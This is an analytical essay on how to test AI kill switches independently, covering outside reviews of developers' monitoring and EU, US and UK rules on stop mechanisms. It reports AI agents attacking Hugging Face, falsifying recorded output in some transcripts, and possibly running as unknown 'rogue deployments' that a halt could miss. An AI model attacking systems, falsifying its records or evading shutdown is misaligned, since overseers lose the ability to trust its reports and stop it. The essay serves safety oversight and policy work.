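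By these measures, an internal unit can be more independent than a hired firm. A large AI company could copy the arrangement by having its testers report to the board, with a budget that the product teams can't cut. This would address the first three arguments reasonably well, but it would do less to reassure a customer who distrusts the company as a whole.

A tester can also lose independence during the work. CrowdStrike and other advisers checked OpenAI's findings, and OpenAI asked them to help identify changes to its technology and procedures as well, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Both tasks are useful, but a firm that has recommended a repair has a stake in it, so somebody else should test that repair.

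### What outsiders have found at AI companies

For METR's three-week examination of its monitoring and some of its security systems, Anthropic gave the tester substantial access and made staff available for questions. He found weaknesses, some of which had been fixed by the time METR published its account in March 2026. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring and also found new weaknesses, according to METR.

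A few person-weeks of outside work found gaps at two of the leading developers. The Anthropic exercise also produced recordings of covert attacks and a small set of test problems that could be reused. Neither exercise shows that the testers succeeded because they were outsiders. An Anthropic engineer from another team might have found the same weaknesses in three weeks, and nobody ran that comparison.

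The Hugging Face investigation was shorter. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators took no payment. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

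The original plan for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* gave the team only two days. In a discussion beneath it, one reader agrees that the limits were surprising but points out that OpenAI invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate. That counts in OpenAI's favour, but it also shows how much the team depended on the company, because one with more to hide could have refused to let them return.

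Outside investigators found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two, so a kill switch would have had to stop far more agents than those accounts implied. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, but it had drawn on the outside investigators' work, so it's unclear what OpenAI would have found alone.

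They also found that agents had deliberately falsified some of the recorded output in more than 7% of the transcripts. Greenblatt explains that the cases they saw were easy to notice. Still, a tester who relies only on transcripts is trusting a record that the agents may be able to alter.

METR has also disagreed publicly with a company that gave it access. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

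For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Such deployments matter for kill switches because a halt may miss agents that nobody knows about.

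The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own private information, and any of them could have withdrawn before approving its release without the public finding out. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these terms. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, though it stands by its conclusions.

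Companies' right to withdraw quietly may matter more than the redactions. In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file. If AI companies can also keep quiet about bad results, the published ones will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR's published summaries of this work cover monitoring, risk and the agents' behaviour. They report no test that measured how long a halt took, from the first harmful action to the last effect.

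### Objections to outside testers

Outsiders know the system less well than its builders do. OpenAI's two-day plan had to grow to six days, and METR's examination of Anthropic relied on staff who could answer questions. A company can reduce the problem by giving the tester documents, time and a knowledgeable engineer, who should explain how the switch works but not choose the scenarios. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. A tester who stays too long may come to share the builder's assumptions, so a term of about three years seems reasonable.

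Giving independent testers access also creates security risks. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The developer had supplied the credits for free, and the key worked only on public models. In May, other attackers searched METR's systems for internal data, and METR learned of it from a tip-off. METR (2026) believes neither group reached sensitive information. It has since tightened its rules on credentials, expanded its monitoring and added alerts for unusual spending.

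These incidents are a reason to limit what testers can access. The tester can work at the company's offices, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, and use accounts that expire when the test ends. The kill switch must also revoke the tester's credentials. If testers can trigger the halt, an attacker could also steal a tester's identity to forge a stop order, so the company should withdraw that power between tests.

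Skilled testers are scarce. If each examination takes three weeks, one person could do at most 17 a year, with no time left to write reports. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but training more testers will take longer than raising money. Companies can save testers' time by asking outsiders to review work instead of doing all of it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a similar METR proposal for incidents. Companies would log every incident and examine the worst in depth, and independent researchers would ideally conduct those examinations or at least review them.

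Paid testers depend on their clients, and the Gujarat trial shows how badly that can turn out. Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. METR took no money for the Hugging Face investigation, but it needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building and will need it again. One reader of the Frontier Risk Report commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies do. Fortune argues for a regulator that could compel companies to cooperate and hand over evidence. Without one, a company can still give up some control by signing a contract that doesn't let it cancel over a bad result.

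Outside testers also make mistakes, as Irregular's misconfigured tests showed. An independent tester has less reason to hide a fault but isn't necessarily competent. The company should check the outsider's test environment as carefully as its own, and somebody else should repeat part of the outsider's work.

### Dividing the work

Builders can test more often than outsiders. They can run the halt command before every release, check each credential daily and repeat a failed trial within minutes, which an outsider who visits twice a year can't do.

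The outside tester should do the work that the builder can't do credibly, starting with choosing the scenarios and dates. For the refund company, the tester might draw a date at random from the next six months and tell only the payment provider and the person with authority to end the drill. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming, even under the new rules, and Duflo and colleagues note that a plant could have run its filters just for the visit.

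The tester should also see the effects directly. The payment provider can give the tester read-only access to the ledger, and the cloud company can share its list of running machines. Relying on screenshots from the refund company's own panel would repeat the fault that the drill exposed.

Back-checks can extend independent checking to the builder's routine tests. Suppose the company's engineers record 299 clean automated halts, and the tester picks 60 at random and repeats them under the same conditions. If 5% of the recorded passes would fail when repeated, the tester has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. This takes a day or so and covers far more trials than the tester could design from scratch.

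The tester should also retest every repair with the details changed. If the retest after the refund company's drill uses the same server and morning schedule, the engineers could pass by fixing only those. The tester could instead start a sub-agent from a different tool and set a schedule for noon.

No regulator assigns testers to the refund company, so it needs another way to get an independent one. Its insurer or its largest customer could choose the tester and set a fee in advance, to be paid whatever the result. Several companies could also pay into a shared fund that assigns testers at random, which would be closer to the Gujarat design.

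### What the test report must state

A test report needs enough detail for readers who weren't there to judge how far to trust the result. METR's reviews offer a partial model. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR listed its evidence, separated public from private material, and explained that the private evidence came from existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees. A kill-switch report should also separate public from private evidence. Because METR's private evidence all came from the company, a kill-switch report should add what the tester saw first-hand.

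For the refund company, the entries might read as follows.

| The report must state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the tester, and any other business between them | The insurer chose the firm for three years at a fixed fee; the firm sells the company nothing else |
| Exactly what the tester tested, and when | The model, harness and halt software in use on 3 March; four releases have followed |
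| What the test left out, and who decided that | The company excluded the backup power supply |
| Who chose the scenarios, and who knew the date | The tester chose them; one manager and the payment provider knew |
| The pass marks, and when the parties agreed them | All five, signed two weeks before the first trial |
| Every trial, including discarded ones | 62 halts; the tester discarded two because the test's own server crashed; the slowest took 74 seconds |
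| What the tester saw directly, and what the company supplied | The tester read the ledger; the company supplied the list of credentials |
| Each failure, its repair and the retest | Three failures; two repairs passed a retest, and the token repair is still waiting for one |
| Any harm or near miss during the test | One planted refund went to the wrong dummy account; no customer lost money |
| What the company removed or asked to change | It removed the provider's name and corrected one date |

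The results should appear separately for each kind of fault. The report should also name the changes that would make it out of date.

A company may reasonably want to keep an unfixed weakness secret, because publishing it would help an attacker. The public version of the report can leave out how the weakness works and still state that it exists, how serious the tester thinks it is and when the company expects to fix it. METR did something like this at Anthropic, announcing that it had found new weaknesses and that some were still unfixed.

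## What laws require, and whether they require a test

A company that publishes a test report like that in December 2026 mostly does so by choice. Laws and bills on stopping AI usually address whether a kill switch must exist, but few require anyone to test it, and fewer require an outside tester. The clearest duty to test a kill function comes from the European rules on computerised trading, which are older than today's AI agents.

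### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

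The duty to test the button comes from Article 9. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must test that it meets the Act's requirements for such systems, including the stop requirement in Article 14. The provider must set the metrics and probability thresholds for passing before testing begins.

But the provider decides what counts as passing the test. The Act sets no maximum stopping time and doesn't mention sub-agents, queued work or credentials that remain active after a halt. A provider could test that the stop button ends a session without checking whether a script is still running.

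The provider is normally the tester too, because Article 43 lets it certify its own compliance for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. An outside body takes part in assessing some biometric systems and many products that already need outside certification, such as medical devices. Article 26 also requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That would help someone like the refund company's on-call engineer, who had no authority to halt the fleet.

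The high-risk duties don't bind anyone yet. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Paying refunds isn't on the list, so the duties probably wouldn't apply to the refund company even then.

### What trading firms already have to do

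Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required EU investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so it can cancel some orders and leave the rest.

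The regulation covers alerts and staff access as well as the kill function itself. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able at any time to reach someone who does.

Every year the firm must assess and validate its trading systems and controls. As part of this, Article 10 requires it to test whether the controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy traffic. The test must use twice as many messages as the firm's busiest minute in the past six months. If the refund company handled 300 requests in its busiest minute, the equivalent test would be to halt the fleet while it handled 600 in a minute.

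The firm's own risk-management staff write the validation report, with help from people who understand the technology. The internal audit department, if the firm has one, then audits the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any faults it describes. So the regulation separates the people who build the kill function from those who validate it and those who audit the report, but it doesn't require anyone from outside the firm to take part.

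Another gap is that a firm can comply without ever holding a live drill, because the stress tests must not affect the live trading systems. The kill function is also limited to cancelling unexecuted orders, so completed trades stand, just as refunds do once the payment service has captured them.

Even so, full annual tests keep the chance that a switch is broken to an average of about 10%, if it develops one hidden fault every five years on average. Without tests, that chance reaches 45% after three years (1 − e^(−0.2 × 3)). An AI agent that placed orders for an EU investment firm would already come under these rules, because the rules apply to any algorithm that decides the details of an order with little or no human involvement.

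### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed U.S. proposal for a mandatory stop is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). A draft dated 13 July covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The refund company rents its model, so the bill would apply to its supplier but would not cover the refund company's own switch.

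Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures that match the size and urgency of the danger. For example, it could require the company to slow the model, cut its computing power, disable one capability, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

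The draft doesn't require a company to test these abilities or hold a drill. The department would publish standards for shutting systems down, but they would be voluntary. Officials must verify a shutdown step only after an emergency, once the department has ordered a company to act and the company has confirmed that it has done so. They can do this through an audit, operational data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This checks the fourth step of a kill switch without relying on the company's word, but it happens after the first time the switch was needed, when a fault would already have done its damage. The department could use its general power to investigate companies earlier, but it wouldn't have to.

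There is also no set stopping time to test against, because a company would have to carry out an order "as soon as practicable". Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair to companies that test, because they can repair what they find without a fine. But the wording also seems to give 30 days to a company that never tests and discovers a defect only during a real shutdown order.

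The draft also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill's introduction, began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that agents inside another company's systems were no longer in a test, since the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but the draft doesn't define "other structured testing". The exclusion is useful for kill-switch drills because a company wouldn't have to report itself when an agent ignored a stop order, but it also means the government wouldn't find out about the failure.

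The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, quotes a supporter who says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. The bill would not guarantee this either, because it would require companies to be able to shut down their models without requiring evidence that they can.

As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it.

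### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the developer decide whether to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy's description of the bill includes no requirement to prove that the switch works. He tried to speed the bill through the Senate on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul blocked him. Eight days later, Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

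The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have NIST, the US standards institute, write guidelines on how to keep track of agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether it is acceptable, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These guidelines would help companies detect a rogue agent. NIST could also describe a standard way to test whether an agent can be halted, but a guideline would not require anyone to run the test.

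The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes closest to requiring an outside tester. WLRN reports that it would require audits of AI developers, scaled to each developer's revenue and resources. A new Commerce Department official could license independent organisations to assess the developers' practices, including how they respond to the risks they detect. An assessor could reasonably treat the kill switch as part of that response. But a licence alone is a weak safeguard, and who chooses and pays the assessor would matter more. The auditors in Gujarat also needed certificates, and many still reported false passes.

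Congress could also end up requiring less testing than the states want. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections, but no bill text has followed. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

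### State audits and a voluntary accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers from 2028. That would address who does the checking, which the federal kill-switch bills do not. Depending on their scope, though, the audits may not show whether an AI agent can be stopped, because an auditor could confirm that a company has a shutdown plan without testing the switch.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to build in a way to shut the models down fully, and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 to check that they complied with the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Two bills from 2025 covered only outside checks. SB 813, as introduced, let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and gave the developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. If developers can choose their certifier,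 they have a reason to look for a lenient one. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct, which would make leniency riskier for auditors.

Newsom returned to the issue in September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to examine how California could persuade or require developers of the most advanced models to build emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to a Hungarian report, Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* ("They want a red button for AI...", 2026).

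On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). An external auditor with enough access could test a kill switch properly. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could refuse to answer the auditor's questions.

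### Britain's proposed drills

Of these AI proposals, only the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) expressly calls for regular drills. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. It would allow ministers to take "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one, if an AI-related security failure posed a catastrophic risk.

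Any regulations that created these powers would also have to place duties on the operators of data centres used for AI. Operators would need the equipment to carry out an order and a secure channel to receive it. They would have to hold "regular emergency exercises" to make sure that an order could arrive safely and take effect. After a shutdown, they would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Failing to meet these duties would be an offence.

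These exercises would test the people and the halt together, which the American bills don't require. But they would start with the minister's order, so they wouldn't show whether anyone would notice a rogue agent in time. The amendment doesn't say how often the exercises should take place or who should judge them, so no outsider has to be involved. It also deals with buildings and the systems inside them, so a data centre could pass every exercise while the refund company's agents ran somewhere else.

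The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026, and the government has rejected powers of this kind.

| Instrument | Must a stop exist? | Must anyone test it? | Who tests? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, before sale | Usually the provider | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Yes, for algorithmic trading | Yes, every year | The firm's risk staff; internal audit reviews the report | In force |
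| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, for the largest developers | No; officials verify each emergency shutdown afterwards | Homeland Security, after an order | In a House committee at last report |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes, for advanced models | Not in its sponsor's description | Nobody named | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No; NIST would write guidelines | No | Nobody named | Introduced |
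| FRONTIER Act | Its main duty is an audit | Only if the assessor includes the switch | Licensed independent bodies | Introduced |
| Illinois SB 315 | Its main duty is an audit | Only if the auditor includes the switch | Independent auditors | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Signatories promise internal controls | Only if the auditor includes the switch | External auditors | Voluntary |
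| UK amendment NC12 | Yes, for AI data centres, if ministers take the powers | Yes, in regular exercises | Nobody named | Government opposed |

### Objections that a testing duty would answer

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, expects companies to meet a kill switch mandate without trying to exceed it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls the likely result "a sort of false baseline of safety". The criticism fits the AI Kill Switch Act well, because a company could meet the Act's minimum with a switch that had never halted anything. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that a baseline for emergencies would be helpful even though it couldn't make AI secure by itself. Both could be right, depending on what the baseline measures.

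A duty to test would require companies to show that their kill switches work, not just that they have them. Companies could then aim only to pass the test. A trading firm, for example, knows a year ahead that it must cope with double the load of its busiest minute, so it can prepare for exactly that. Regulators can limit this by letting an independent tester choose the scenarios and by publishing each company's slowest stopping time. Customers could then compare companies, which would encourage the competition on safety that Thierer fears a mandate would end.

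Critics also worry that a shutdown would affect too much at once. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. The thresholds in H.R. 9917 would exclude nearly all such software, but the software may well run on a model that the bill covers. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work that depends on a model could be disrupted overnight. Testing the scope of a shutdown would reveal such disruption before an emergency, and so would rehearsing the move to a backup model, one of the milder measures in the bill.

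Some opponents of the bill already call for testing. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article by lawyers and technologists, argues that regulation should concentrate on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, also an opinion article, proposes mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead. Companies have ways to halt their AI systems whether or not Congress requires them, and those deserve testing too. A law that required this testing without requiring a kill switch would give these critics much of what they want.

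### Objections that it would answer only in part

The CyberScoop article mainly objects that a mandatory kill switch is a backdoor, a weakness built in on purpose that attackers will look for. It compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The article acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since the chip exposed private messages, whereas a kill switch could shut down a service.

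The comparison is weaker still because the bill would not give the government a switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, and that each company would carry out the order itself. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet can already cut customers off, as Anthropic did in June. The bill would add another sender of stop orders. Someone who convincingly impersonated the department could get a company to shut down its own model.

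The British amendment requires a secure channel for orders, but the draft of H.R. 9917 does not. Testers can examine the risk of forged orders by sending one and recording whether staff verify it before they act. A passed test would show only that staff caught the forgeries the tester thought of. If every large developer followed the same procedure, a forgery that worked against one could work against all of them.

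A test also covers only agents somebody can find. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness cut off from one company's model can switch to another's, including a Chinese one, and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That may be true of a harness nobody can locate, but the refund company knows where its harness runs and can shut it down there. H.R. 9917 deals with the model and would leave that harness running.

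A testing requirement would not address foreign competition. Thierer points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so a mandate could put American developers at a disadvantage, and required tests would add to their costs. The CyberScoop article adds that foreign governments may avoid American agents that Washington can order offline. A successful test would not ease that concern, because it would confirm that the shutdown works.

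### Who may give the order

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. According to Világgazdaság, giving the switch to the state would give it great power over private companies, but giving it to developers would leave the last safeguard with firms that are racing one another to build more powerful models.

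Testing can show what a switch shuts off, but not who should control it. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarises Rozenshtein's article, says the June shutdown exposed the lack of a coherent legal framework for when the US government may act against a frontier model. Thierer considers a government-mandated switch over any communications technology extremely dangerous if officials abuse it. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of such fears. A well-tested switch makes the risk of abuse slightly worse, because it also carries out unjustified orders quickly and completely.

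Protection against a bad order has to come from the law. H.R. 9917 would require each order to be proportionate. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Asking the department to reconsider would not suspend the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department's deadline to answer. The British amendment would require the minister to report to Parliament within seven days and let the High Court order compensation, at least where officials had shut systems down themselves.
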